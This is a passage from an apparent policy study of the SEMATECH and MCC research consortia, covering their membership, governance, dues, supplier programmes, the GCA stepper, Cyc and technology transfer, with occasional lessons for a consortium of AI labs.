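In 1988 the Japanese chip maker NEC, which had a factory in the United States, asked to join SEMATECH and offered to contribute some of its manufacturing technology. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Robert Noyce, SEMATECH's new chief executive, answered that the consortium was for the benefit of American taxpayers and American industry. SEMATECH turned NEC away. Irwin and Klenow name the rejected company as Hitachi's American subsidiary, but Flamm and Wang agree with the 1988 report, so NEC is more likely unless both companies applied.

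Noyce's critics replied that Japan led in manufacturing technology, the area SEMATECH wanted to improve, so NEC had more to teach than to learn. They also doubted that anyone could keep such knowledge inside one country. IBM and Texas Instruments were making some of their latest chips in Japan with local staff, and SEMATECH let its members form joint ventures with foreign companies. By 1992 IBM was developing a memory chip with Toshiba and Siemens, and Advanced Micro Devices was working with Fujitsu.

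The refusal made more sense politically. Congress had just agreed to pay half the budget because American companies were losing to Japanese ones, and would have found it hard to defend a subsidy that helped NEC. The law described SEMATECH as a consortium of firms "in the United States semiconductor industry", which might have covered a foreign company with an American factory. But a consortium that gets public money by citing the threat from a foreign rival can hardly admit that rival, even if the rival's knowledge would be valuable.

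The restriction lasted about as long as the subsidy. In 1998 five companies from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan joined a new subsidiary, but Japanese companies were not invited (Dunn, *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH*). NEC's chip business joined another SEMATECH subsidiary in July 2006 (Semiconductor Digest, 2006), eighteen years after the first refusal.

American equipment suppliers formed their own association, SEMI/SEMATECH, which received a voting seat on SEMATECH's board. This gave them more say than Canon and Nikon had in the VLSI Project. But by 1992 the association's 138 members shared one vote, while each chip company had its own representative, so the suppliers could explain their problems to the board but could not outvote their customers.

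### Boards and chief executives

SEMATECH's board set general policy and chose the chief executive. A technical board under it, with people from the member companies, set research priorities, and smaller groups advised on individual projects. The companies sent senior executives, and GAO considered their attention an important reason for SEMATECH's achievements. For example, when important projects fell behind, the executives asked for corrective action, and SEMATECH's managers responded by tracking each project's milestones in more detail. Senior executives could also change how their own companies dealt with suppliers, which a research manager could not have done.

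At first the consortium had no full-time leader. Gordon Moore, who had founded Intel with Noyce, told the National Research Council that this had contributed to its slow start, along with disagreement among the members about what they expected to gain. Noyce took over in 1988. He had enough standing in the industry to press other chief executives to lend SEMATECH some of their best engineers. With the board's approval, he also decided to complete only part of SEMATECH's fab (its chip factory) in 1989 and to spend substantial sums on projects at companies and federal laboratories instead. This was a large change so early on, because the members had planned to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house. He could make it without renegotiating a government contract.

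William Spencer succeeded Noyce in 1990 and stayed until 1997. Under him SEMATECH removed a layer of management, cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992, and planned to reach about 20 in 1993. He also reorganised the consortium around a new long-range plan. In an article that CSIS quotes, Spencer and Peter Grindley attribute SEMATECH's ability to change direction to its central organisation and experienced managers.

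In a later talk, summarised in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, Spencer said a consortium needs stable funding and ties to many universities, for ideas and for graduates to hire. SEMATECH had a place in the President's budget each year, so it did not have to fight for money within an agency. Most important, he said, a consortium needs the industry's best people, who will go only if the assignment helps their careers. He recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Spencer was describing the success of an organisation he had run, but his emphasis on people also fits MCC's experience.

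MCC's chief executives had more trouble keeping their members' confidence. Inman found that member companies offered researchers they could spare, so he hired about 90% of the staff from elsewhere, which left the companies with few of their own people at MCC. Employees remembered MCC under Inman as a researcher's paradise. After he left in 1986, his successor, Grant Dove, shortened the timetables of many projects to satisfy the members and spent most of his time persuading them to stay.

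Craig Fields, who followed Dove, tried to make money from research that the members were not using. He encouraged researchers to form spin-off companies, gave staff shares in them, and in September 1992 set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to license and sell technology. The board approved it unanimously, but directors later worried that researchers were choosing work with spin-offs in mind and that MCC was losing good people to Ventures. A small chip company then sued over a business partner that Ventures had taken on, and a jury awarded more than $26 million against MCC. By then, MCC's annual revenue had fallen from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million. MCC settled for an undisclosed sum. Fields had already resigned, and his successor closed Ventures.

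MCC's legal form probably made this episode more likely, because a for-profit company can reasonably seek income from licences and shares. But MCC's members were also its customers, and most had joined to get technology for their own products. A consortium can allow spin-offs if the members agree beforehand who may start one, who shares the profit, and who bears the legal risk.

### The complaint of smaller companies

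SEMATECH's most persistent American critic was T. J. Rodgers, the founder of Cypress Semiconductor, a chip maker with sales of about $200 million in 1990. He told Postrel and Postrel, in *The New Mr. Chips*, that the government was paying large companies for problems they had mostly caused themselves, and that the industry leaders in such schemes were those with "the best lobbyist in Washington". In *High-Tech Hoax*, an article adapted from his testimony, Rodgers objected that the consortium had begun with only fourteen giants out of hundreds of American chip companies. Reason magazine added that the Defense Science Board panel that recommended federal support included people from companies that later joined SEMATECH.

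Some smaller companies also said they could not afford to join. Irwin and Klenow report that Cypress and others objected to the dues and to sending their best engineers to Austin for a year or more. For Cypress, the dues are the less convincing objection. At the standard rate of 1% of sales, it would have owed about $2 million on sales of $200 million. Rodgers said the company spent 26% of its sales on research, or about $52 million, so the dues would have equalled roughly 4% of its research budget. Losing several senior engineers could have hurt a company that size more. Cypress would also have had little influence over the programme in return, since the number of people a member could send to SEMATECH generally depended on what it paid.

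The minimum was a larger obstacle for companies smaller than Cypress. In 1992 GAO interviewed senior executives at ten American chip makers outside the consortium, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford $1 million a year. Their companies had received at most slight benefits from SEMATECH's research, but half of the executives thought the consortium was improving the industry's competitive position at least moderately.

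The dues look less unfair given what each company could do with the results. A company that paid the minimum had access to the same $200 million programme as one that paid fifteen times as much. But a large manufacturer can apply a better process to far more chips, so it gains more in total from the same discovery. The value a small member got depended on how much of the research suited its products, which the largest companies influenced most.

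Outsiders had a stronger case against SEMATECH's early rules on equipment. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Smaller chip makers' taxes therefore helped fund equipment that their larger competitors could use first. Suppliers also disliked the restriction on their sales. SEMATECH dropped the one-year ban in late 1991 but kept members' right to buy first, which could still put them six to nine months ahead.

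The usual defence of such privileges is that companies will not pay for what they can get for free. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that studied the industry, told GAO that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless members received specific competitive benefits. GAO agreed, and was unsure whether lower dues would attract small companies. It suggested a cheaper associate membership, like the one MCC already had. Four of the ten executives said that information about the research or access to seminars and technical papers would help them most. Because the public was paying, GAO thought a consortium should consider giving smaller companies some access.

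Few newcomers joined on the original terms. Moore said one of SEMATECH's disappointments was that essentially no new American companies had become members, although the number of chip companies had grown rapidly.

Very low fees can solve this problem only if someone else pays for the research. Natcast's *Membership Pricing* (2024) listed fees for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research consortium that Congress created in 2022 with a large public budget. A company with revenue of $50 million would have paid between $2,500 and $7,500, compared with $1 million at SEMATECH. The highest fee, for companies with revenue above $50 billion, was $450,000. It would have taken 223 companies paying that fee to raise the $100 million a year that SEMATECH's members paid.

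## Choosing the joint work and leaving out what rivals will not share

Once members had agreed what to pay, they had to choose research that all of them could use and were willing to share. SEMATECH's first plan involved manufacturing knowledge that its members wanted to keep to themselves, and they largely replaced the plan within two years. MCC's programmes were mostly further from any product. That made the work easier to share, but members found it harder to say what they were getting for their money.

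### SEMATECH's shared factory

The 1987 plan centred on SEMATECH's own fab, where staff on loan from member companies would run silicon wafers (discs that each hold hundreds of chips) through the whole manufacturing process and look for ways to improve it. This cooperation between rivals (horizontal cooperation) was sensitive because they competed partly on how well they made their chips.

GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) describes the plan's three phases by the width of the lines in a circuit. SEMATECH would first show that it could make chips with lines 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the standard at the time. It would then match the Japanese companies at 0.5 microns by the end of 1990 and overtake them at 0.35 microns by the end of 1992.

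Planners held more than 20 workshops with members and suppliers, and contractors built the fab in 32 weeks, while a similar one typically took about two years. To save more time, SEMATECH used two chip designs that members already knew how to make. IBM provided a DRAM that stored 4 million bits. AT&T provided a smaller static random access memory (SRAM) chip, along with partly processed wafers and staff from two of its plants. SEMATECH completed its first SRAM chips on March 27, 1989, three days ahead of schedule.

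The next step would normally have been to raise the yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that work. But AT&T considered its SRAM technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not give the other members the step-by-step data on how to make the chip. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that the members would therefore gain nothing from a higher yield.

### How the plan changed

SEMATECH changed course in several steps during 1989:

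1. In February its technical board cut back the work on IBM's DRAM to the later part of the process, in which the factory wires the chip's components together. The board of directors approved this in April.
2. In April a new operating plan moved the 0.5-micron target back to the end of 1991 and the 0.35-micron target to the middle of 1993.
3. In May SEMATECH hired Hewlett-Packard to design test chips for the second phase. All the members would receive the process data for these chips, which avoided the problem with AT&T's.
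4. Also in May, managers reorganised the staff into project teams and gave more attention to individual machines. The chief operating officer explained that making wafers from beginning to end "duplicates what member companies do".
5. In the same year an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced fabs from American suppliers. SEMATECH responded by giving suppliers a higher priority. It reduced its spending on manufacturing methods and stopped work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips.

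During 1990 SEMATECH raised its planned spending on outside research, mainly for suppliers' equipment, from $84 million to $137 million, or more than 60% of its budget, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). The actual shift toward outside research may have been smaller, since GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) puts it at about 48% of the 1991 budget. By 1992 the fab was running at only about 60% of capacity.

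Ham and colleagues attribute this turn to vertical cooperation mainly to the members' reluctance to share process technology. GAO puts more weight on the decline of the suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) adds that SEMATECH could hardly imitate mass production without making commercial chips, which its rules prohibited, and that members were spending far more on their own manufacturing research. These explanations are compatible, since the members' secrecy made the first plan unproductive and the suppliers' decline gave them a more useful task.

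SEMATECH seriously considered closing its fab. Bill George, a Motorola executive who became SEMATECH's chief operating officer in March 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that he had carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab". He found enough reasons to keep it open, but gave up the ability to produce in volume.

GAO thought SEMATECH could have avoided some of this expense by studying the suppliers at the start. It might then have built a cheaper fab for testing individual machines. The criticism is fair, although suppliers' executives had helped write the first plan. DARPA voiced some concern, according to CSIS, that SEMATECH was giving up longer-term research to develop equipment, but the consortium made the change without a serious dispute.

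### Why members could share work on equipment

The wafer stepper shows why equipment suited a group of competitors. The machine aligns a wafer with a mask, which is a plate carrying the circuit pattern, and projects light through the mask onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. It exposes one small area, then moves the wafer and repeats. The factory then etches the pattern into the surface. A chip could need 8 to 20 patterned layers, so a stepper had to place each one accurately over those below it.

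Chip makers built their own machines in the industry's early days, but by the 1980s they mostly bought them from specialists. A stepper that broke down less often would help every member that used it, and each company could still keep its circuit designs and process details secret.

Improving a supplier's machine alone was also expensive for a chip maker, because its rivals could later buy the same machine. Intel and IBM had each led the industry through a change to larger wafers, which meant paying suppliers to develop new equipment and promising to buy it. Representatives of both companies told Ham and colleagues that the costs had outweighed the advantage of having the equipment first.

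The suppliers needed the help. Most had annual sales below $20 million, and they had to produce a new generation of equipment every three years on average. American companies' share of the world market for lithography equipment, which includes steppers, fell from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988. When GAO surveyed executives at 31 suppliers, 26 said that chip makers gave them little financial support, and 21 said that chip makers did not share data on how the suppliers' machines performed. Without that data, a supplier could not easily learn why its machines failed in a working factory. Members also learned from talking to one another, and several told GAO that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

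SEMATECH's members could agree to improve a stepper and still compete to receive it first. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, an article in the policy journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that chips earn the most just after an improvement in lithography, before competitors have the new machines. Early delivery was therefore valuable, and suppliers used it to reward their best customers.

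### Contracts with suppliers

SEMATECH paid for equipment through two main types of contract. Joint development projects created new machines and materials, and SEMATECH aimed to pay 30% of their cost. Equipment improvement projects improved existing machines, and SEMATECH aimed to pay 10%. The supplier paid the rest. By the end of June 1990, SEMATECH had signed 22 development contracts and 13 improvement contracts. It concentrated on equipment because it could not also afford to support materials suppliers properly.

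Thirteen of the 31 suppliers in GAO's 1990 survey had contracts with SEMATECH, and 11 of those rated its benefits as good or excellent. They had an interest in the programme continuing. But executives at 16 of the 31 companies either doubted that SEMATECH would significantly strengthen American suppliers as a whole or were unsure. Some thought only companies with contracts would benefit. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) reported that two projects with principal American suppliers were behind schedule.

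These development contracts could improve a supplier's technology, but the supplier might still be sold to a foreign company. Semi-Gas Systems made equipment for handling the gases used in fabs. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer said that a joint project had made the company's system ten times better at keeping gases pure, and had probably put it two years ahead of any competitor. In April 1990, Semi-Gas's American parent announced that it would sell the company to Nippon Sanso of Japan.

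Choosing which suppliers to support was contentious. Robert Graham, the head of the equipment maker Novellus, complained to the Los Angeles Times that SEMATECH's managers were acting as "kingmakers" by backing one company for each technology, usually the biggest. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress objected that some of the money went back to members. For example, one of Applied Materials' contracts involved joint work with Intel, a member. SEMATECH put the share returning to members at 4 to 5% of $160 million in equipment contracts, or about $6 million to $8 million. That is too little to suggest that the programme was mainly a way of paying members, but it has no bearing on Graham's complaint about favouring large suppliers.

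Some staff lent by member companies arrived in Austin with company projects that had little to do with SEMATECH's strategy, and managers competed for contract money. According to CSIS, SEMATECH set up an investment council with published rules for choosing between proposals. An AI consortium that relies on borrowed staff could expect the same competition between projects.

### Common tests and comparisons

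Suppliers often could not afford a clean room for testing machines under factory conditions. SEMATECH reserved a third of its own clean room for this, and its engineers worked there beside the suppliers' staff. It also developed common methods for deciding whether a machine was ready for use, so suppliers did not have to satisfy each customer separately.

SEMATECH first planned to test new machines in a complete production line. It later used "short-loop" tests, in which engineers tested each machine on its own and used computer models to predict how it would perform in a full line. CSIS reports that this gave equally accurate results 25% faster. It also reduced the need for a complete manufacturing process, which members had been least willing to cooperate on.

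Members were willing to compare some results if other members could not tell whose they were. In what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking, each company submitted about 50 measures of its performance and could identify only its own figures in the results. One member discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any of the others and used the data to negotiate a lower rate.

In June 1990, SEMATECH's members approved guidelines called Partnering for Total Quality. They agreed to share plans and performance data with their main suppliers and to support the suppliers' development work. By 1992, executives at 23 of 26 suppliers had told GAO that relations with the members had improved since the guidelines began.

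### Calculating the cost of ownership

Chip makers often judged the same machine differently because one looked mainly at its price and another at its reliability. SEMATECH gave them a common method, the cost-of-ownership model. It added service, breakdowns and the effect on factory yield to the purchase price. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Cost per good wafer = (yearly share of the price + yearly running costs + value of ruined wafers) ÷ number of good wafers a year

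Suppose a chip maker is choosing between two steppers. Each would last five years, process 40 wafers an hour and be scheduled to run 8,000 hours a year. A wafer at this stage is worth $500. These figures are invented.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $2 million | $3 million |
| Yearly share of the price | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Yearly running costs | $300,000 | $300,000 |
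| Share of scheduled time it works | 60% | 80% |
| Wafers processed a year | 192,000 | 256,000 |
| Share of wafers ruined | 1% | 0.5% |
| Value of ruined wafers | $960,000 | $640,000 |
| Good wafers a year | 190,080 | 254,720 |
| **Cost per good wafer** | **$8.73** | **$6.05** |

Machine B costs 50% more to buy, but each good wafer costs about 30% less. The maker of machine A can also use the calculation to see what to improve. Halving the number of ruined wafers would lower the cost per good wafer to $6.18, while raising the machine's working time to 80% instead would lower it only to $7.81.

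The method was easy to share because a member could enter its own wafer values and breakdown rates without showing them to anyone. One supplier's executive told GAO that a standard model would especially help small companies that could not afford to develop their own. SEMATECH's later project on 300-millimetre wafers also used the method.

### The industry roadmap

Improving one machine was of limited use if the equipment and materials it depended on were not ready. A new stepper needs suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings, which come from different suppliers. From the early 1990s the American chip industry coordinated this work through a technology roadmap, a shared forecast of what manufacturers would need and when.

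Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes how the chip industry's roadmap worked. Chip makers and suppliers jointly listed the technologies that the next generations of chips would require and agreed on when each had to be ready. They then looked for "showstoppers", missing technologies that could hold up the whole schedule, and put more research into those. SEMATECH provided technical leadership. Suppliers could see from the roadmap what their customers would want several years ahead, and no chip maker had to disclose a future product.

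The first official edition of the roadmap, in 1994, assumed that new generations of manufacturing technology would keep arriving about every three years. SEMATECH had already adopted a long-range plan to cut the interval to two years. The next generation, with features of 250 nanometres, arrived a year earlier than predicted, and the 1997 edition assumed two-year intervals from then on. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part in later editions.

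Flamm believes this coordination accelerated progress, but he also points to growing global competition. Companies had strong reasons to move faster anyway, so the roadmap's contribution is uncertain. It was probably most useful in helping suppliers keep up with one another.

Some in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace because each new generation cost so much, but no chip maker could safely slow down while its rivals might carry on. An agreement to slow down together would have raised the antitrust problem that American carmakers had faced in the 1960s. Flamm credits the 1984 Act with helping the roadmap to flourish, because antitrust authorities might otherwise have been suspicious of such close coordination.

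### GCA, the supplier that nobody had promised to buy from

SEMATECH's most expensive project was an attempt to rescue GCA, an American stepper maker that Nikon and Canon had overtaken. General Signal, an American industrial company, bought GCA for $70 million to $80 million, including its debts, according to Tech Monitor. SEMATECH then spent about as much on helping GCA, $75 million by CSIS's figure.

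SEMATECH wanted to make GCA's optical stepper reliable enough for American fabs, so that they would not depend on Japanese machines. It paid for 14 steppers and placed them with four members, which provided space and staff and collected data on how the steppers performed in different factories. This addressed the complaint that chip makers kept such data from their suppliers.

According to Issues in Science and Technology, the American lithography machines became competitive with Nikon's and Canon's, but the leading American chip makers did not want to switch. They doubted that the American lithography companies could produce enough machines and support them properly. They also had good relationships with Nikon or Canon, which gave them early access to new equipment. Their contributions to SEMATECH gave them the right to buy the American tools first but did not oblige them to buy any.

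General Signal's chip-equipment division lost about $7 million in the first nine months of 1992, on sales of $135 million. When General Signal put the division up for sale, Tech Monitor doubted that it would attract many buyers. GCA closed in May 1993, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of chip making.

Each member's decision was reasonable, because switching to GCA meant taking a considerable risk on a supplier that might not survive, for a machine about as good as the one it already had. But GCA could not become a safer choice unless several large customers ordered from it. SEMATECH's money paid for a better machine but did not address this problem.

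Before spending most of the money, SEMATECH could have asked each member to promise to buy a certain number of steppers if GCA met agreed targets for accuracy, reliability and support by a fixed date. If too few members had signed, SEMATECH would have known early that the project was unlikely to save GCA.

A second American lithography business is a partial comparison. In May 1990 Perkin-Elmer sold most of its optical lithography division to Silicon Valley Group. As part of the sale, IBM agreed to help pay for a new stepper and to buy a substantial number, and SEMATECH added a development contract. The business lasted until 2001, when the Dutch company ASML completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group. IBM's commitment probably helped, but the business also differed in having a promising new technology. It still struggled to find enough customers besides IBM. ASML, which already sold to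 chip makers that could not get early access to Japanese machines, became the market leader in 2002.

American chip makers bought other American equipment during these years. Motorola said 80% of the chip-making equipment at its Austin plant came from the United States, and Intel planned to buy $150 million more from American suppliers, according to Tech Monitor. GCA's particular difficulty was that its customers already had suppliers they trusted and had not promised to leave them, so its failure does not show that supporting suppliers was a mistake.

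### MCC's four programmes and Cyc

MCC's four early programmes looked much further ahead than SEMATECH's work:

- **Packaging** dealt with connecting chips to one another and to the rest of a computer. Better connections could make machines smaller, faster and cheaper.
- **Software** research looked for better ways to design and build large programs.
- **Computer-aided design** produced tools to help engineers design complicated chips.
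- **Advanced computer architecture** covered artificial intelligence, databases, parallel processing and the ways in which people interact with computers. It was the closest match to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

MCC's packaging work resembled SEMATECH's later work on equipment, because chip and computer makers needed better connections whatever products they sold. The architecture programme was more speculative. MCC spent heavily on it and was reportedly the largest customer of both Symbolics and Lisp Machines, which made specialised computers for artificial intelligence.

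MCC's best-known project was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. The expert systems of the time, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists, could do well on a narrow subject but made absurd mistakes outside it. Lenat thought they lacked common sense, so his team set out to write down a very large number of everyday facts and rules in a formal language that a computer could reason with.

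Suppose Cyc contains the rule that a mother is older than her child. If a database lists Anna as Ben's mother, the program can infer that Anna is older than Ben and flag a record that gives her the later date of birth, even if nobody wrote a check for that error. But people rely on an enormous number of such rules without noticing them, and Lenat's team had to enter them largely by hand. Lenat expected the work to take about a decade.

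Cyc was relatively easy for competitors to share because general facts about the world gave none of them a particular advantage. It also addressed a weakness in many kinds of software, but it is hard to name a member's product that depended on it. In the mid-1990s Lenat moved the project from MCC to a separate company, Cycorp, which continued it for decades.

MCC found long projects difficult to sustain because members could cut back on individual programmes. For example, if a sponsor has an 80% chance of renewing its support each year, it has about a 51% chance of renewing three times in a row and an 11% chance of renewing ten times in a row. A manager who wanted to keep sponsors therefore had good reason to promise results within two or three years, even if the original problem needed ten.

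The members' three-year head start on using results also favoured near-term work, because it most helped companies that could turn a result into a product quickly. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations were replacing the specialised machines that much artificial intelligence research had depended on. These pressures, and the difficulty of moving results into members' products, help explain why Grant Dove shortened MCC's timetables.

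SEMATECH faced similar demands but kept some long-range work separate from its equipment projects. It gave about $10 million a year, 5% of its budget, to university centres that also worked with federal laboratories. The SRC helped manage the contracts. This was a small commitment compared with MCC's ambitions, but no centre's funding depended on each member deciding every year whether to support it.

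### A test for the agenda

These cases suggest that most members should need a joint project's result, that they should be able to share the work without giving up an important advantage, and that someone should be ready to use the result.

| Project | Do members need it? | Can they share the work? | Who is ready to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AT&T's SRAM process | Few do | No, AT&T kept the data | Only AT&T |
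| Cost-of-ownership model | Yes | Yes, with private figures | Equipment buyers and suppliers |
| GCA's stepper | Yes, for those worried about relying on Japan | Mostly | Too few buyers |
| Industry roadmap | Yes | Yes, if it leaves out product plans | Suppliers and research managers |
| Cyc | Possibly, in the long run | Yes | No clear user at the time |

The conditions can conflict, because work that is close to use is often also close to a member's products. According to GAO's summary, the federal advisory council on SEMATECH judged in its 1989 report that the consortium's goals were far enough from products for rivals to cooperate, but near enough to be useful within a commercially significant time.

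Founders can check each condition before they commit much money. They can ask members what they expect to buy or build, as SEMATECH did in 1989, and find out which data each member will share. They should also ask for a named team or customer that will use the result. For expensive projects, GCA's experience suggests getting a written commitment from that team or customer.

Work that passes this test may still leave out something the public needs. SEMATECH concentrated on the standard silicon technology used in mass-market chips, which suited its largest members. The Department of Defense also wanted specialised, low-volume chips and chips made from other materials, such as gallium arsenide, and had to fund much of the research on them separately. Gallium arsenide chips later became essential to mobile phones, as Issues in Science and Technology notes, so the members' priorities also left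 out a technology that would sell.

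## Getting results into member companies without leaking secrets

A consortium's research is worth little to a member company until someone there uses it. Technology transfer, which means getting a consortium's results into its members' products and processes, usually takes detailed conversation between the people who did the work and the people who will apply it, and that is also how a company's secrets reach its rivals. MCC's members told its researchers little about their own problems, and then made little use of the results. SEMATECH did better, largely because engineers on loan from its members did much of the work.

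### MCC's unread reports

MCC's founders expected transferring technology to the members to be their central problem, according to Texas Monthly. They planned for the members to lend researchers to MCC for several years, then have them return and explain the new technology to their colleagues. But the members would not lend their best people, so Inman hired most of the researchers elsewhere. By his account this got MCC better scientists, but most of them had no former colleagues at the companies that were supposed to use the results. Some came from universities and did not know the industry.

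MCC relied instead on written reports and meetings of a scientific advisory panel. Inman learned early that people weren't reading the reports. Those who did were often junior employees with little influence over what their companies developed. David Gibson described readers who found something useful in a report and wanted to talk to the researchers, but their companies would not pay for the trip. One of them worked in Dallas and needed only two days in Austin, and his company had paid millions of dollars to join MCC.

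Laszlo Belady, who oversaw MCC's software research, thought the companies also sent the wrong visitors. A development engineer could have judged whether a result would improve a product. Companies sometimes sent a researcher instead, who saw MCC as a competitor for the company's research budget and so had a reason to find fault. NCR was an exception, and regularly sent scientists to Austin to look for technology it could use.

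Results that reached a member company did not always reach the engineers who designed its products. In *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, Jerry Werner, who directed technology transfer for MCC's computer-aided design programme from 1984 to 1990, recalls that MCC's work often sat unused in the members' "receptor groups", the teams that received it. He also faults MCC's researchers, who often chose projects that interested them over the members' most pressing problems and didn't consider who would use a result until too late in the project.

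MCC had promised its members five or ten dollars' worth of research for every dollar they paid. Many of them felt they were not even getting their dollar back. A company that pays a fifth of a programme's cost gets access to five times what it spent, as promised. But if it can use only a tenth of the results, each dollar buys 50 cents' worth of useful research, and the company would have done better on its own.

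Secrecy made the mismatch worse. Werner told Texas Monthly that members found it hard to describe their problems in detail because they feared competitors would hear about them. MCC's researchers therefore had to guess what the companies needed.

Researchers at the University of Texas studied these difficulties as they happened. Gibson, Smilor and Avery (1989), in *R&D consortia and technology transfer*, traced some of them to differences in values between a consortium and its member companies, and singled out mode, initiative and continuity as three aspects of transfer. MCC seems to have been weak in all three. It relied heavily on documents, its own staff usually had to initiate contact, and few people moved between Austin and the companies. Gibson and Everett Rogers later wrote *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, an IC2 Institute history of MCC from Inman's leadership to Fields's. It treats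 transfer as a central management question for any group of competing companies.

### What the companies used and what they left

The clearest failure was in computer-aided design. From 1985 to 1988 MCC wrote 70% of its chip-design programs in LISP, a language favoured by AI researchers. LISP was good for making prototypes quickly, but none of MCC's members ever adopted it. Before MCC could rescue the project, a new industry had begun selling software that did the same job. An MCC spokesman called the programme the closest thing the consortium had to a failure. An engineer on loan from a member's design department could have warned the team about LISP in the first few months.

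Other results worked but found no sponsor. Katherine Hammer wrote software that automatically translated data moving between databases. None of the member companies that had paid for her research had a product team ready to invest in bringing the software to market, so she left in 1990 to run a spin-off, Evolutionary Technologies. Its sales were $3.5 million in its first full year and twice that in its second.

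A company may also have good reason not to use a consortium's research. Steve Redfield and his colleagues at MCC worked on holographic storage, which uses a laser to record data in a transparent crystal. MCC funded a spin-off, Tamarack Storage Devices, for a year and then lost interest. Holographic storage never replaced magnetic disks, so the members probably lost little by not pursuing it.

MCC's hardware division, which worked on packaging, was its most productive. It improved modules that hold several chips in one package, designed a more compact wiring board for them, and helped develop tape-automated bonding, a method of attaching chips to flexible plastic film from reels. Barry Whalen, who ran the division from 1984 to 1989, had spent twenty years at the technology company TRW. That experience probably helped, but packaging was also closer to what the members already made. Many corporate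 clients also used MCC's neural network software, which was good at reading handwriting.

Fields tried to improve transfer by linking researchers' pay to members' satisfaction and giving members the first chance to invest in developing a result. His successor, John McRary, preferred the founders' original plan. He wanted "lots of assignees from the member companies", and pointed to SEMATECH as a consortium that used them well.

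### Two years in Austin

SEMATECH wanted assignees to make up half of its technical staff, and it exceeded that target:

| Date | Assignees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | 181 | 51% of posts in the operating divisions |
| March 1991 | 212 | 63% of management and technical posts in those divisions |
| 1992 | not given | about 60% of technical staff |

Assignees typically stayed for two years. With 212 of them in Austin, about 106 would finish each year, or between seven and eight for each of the fourteen members. GAO counted somewhat fewer, with 79 returning to their companies between June 1990 and mid-May 1991. The number also varied by company, because how many people a member could send depended on its dues. In 1991 one member had 38 assignees and another had two, so the smaller one could expect about one engineer to return each year.

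SEMATECH wanted member companies to send people with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15% of their field. A senior assignee told GAO that his company also wanted people who had worked there for about five years, long enough to know whom to talk to when they returned. The company screened seven applicants for each one it sent for an interview. SEMATECH filled jobs in finance, law and communications with permanent employees, because those jobs had little to do with transferring results to member companies.

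In practice, SEMATECH applied a lower standard to assignees when it was hiring quickly. GAO checked the files of 20 randomly chosen assignees and found interview ratings for 16. Ten had at least one rating of "outstanding", while the other six had nothing better than "acceptable". Five of those six had arrived in late 1988 or January 1989, when the staff was expanding rapidly.

SEMATECH made it easier for companies to lend good people by reimbursing assignees' salaries and by not hiring an assignee permanently unless the member agreed. Without the hiring rule, a company that sent its best engineer would have risked losing that engineer to the consortium. Rival AI labs would have even more reason to want such a rule, and might extend it to stop members from recruiting one another's assignees. They would need legal advice first, since agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers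 can break antitrust law.

### What SEMATECH sent home

SEMATECH's first formal transfer was the design of its own fab. In November 1988 it gave every member a set of blueprints, specifications, schedules and manuals, and more than 200 people came to Austin for a three-day workshop and a tour. SEMATECH later sent out an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions. Participants complained that they should have received the documents before the workshop so they could ask better questions.

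Some of the knowledge had already reached member companies by then. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), the federal advisory council's report, notes that IBM engineers had studied the Austin building while designing their own factory, and that assignees who had worked on the building had taken what they learned back to their companies. SEMATECH officials said that six members planned to copy the technology in new or upgraded fabs. In 1991, two of the seven member executives GAO interviewed said their companies had used the technology to build new fabs.

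The same seven executives named other results their companies had used. Four companies had adopted SEMATECH's methods for evaluating and improving equipment, and two had adopted its tools for controlling defects and managing yield. They also named a computer model of a factory, a system that used ozone to control bacteria in factory water, and one of GCA's steppers. All seven sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, so they were not neutral, but they could point to specific things in their own factories, which Honeywell's vice president could not do for MCC.

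When GAO asked which transfer method worked best, five of the seven chose personal contact through the assignees. One preferred workshops and seminars, and one written reports. SEMATECH used all of these, and averaged five visitors a day from member companies in 1989. Mayer expected its transfer operation to resemble a commercial company's marketing department, with staff in Austin working alongside a transfer manager at each member. MCC's reports had often arrived at companies where nobody was responsible for finding a use for them.

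Even a willing company could not always use a result right away. It might not be able to install a better machine until it built a new fab, so a consortium that judges transfer after a year or two will miss some of its successes.

### How rivals came to trust one another

Assignees were wary of sharing at first, including the engineer whose company had told her to lock her file cabinet. Spencer told the National Academies that this wariness faded as people saw that their companies had been working separately on the same problems and could save time and money by solving them together.

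Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, studied this change from inside the consortium. They watched people at work in SEMATECH, interviewed them and read its records. They then used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their explanation from patterns in the evidence and do not begin with a hypothesis to test. They arranged what they found under three headings:

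- **Early disorder.** SEMATECH began in confusion, with much about the organisation still ambiguous.
- **A moral community.** People and companies began contributing to the industry without expecting an immediate or specific return.
- **New structure.** The founders and others devised ways to encourage cooperation, and these gradually became the consortium's normal practices.

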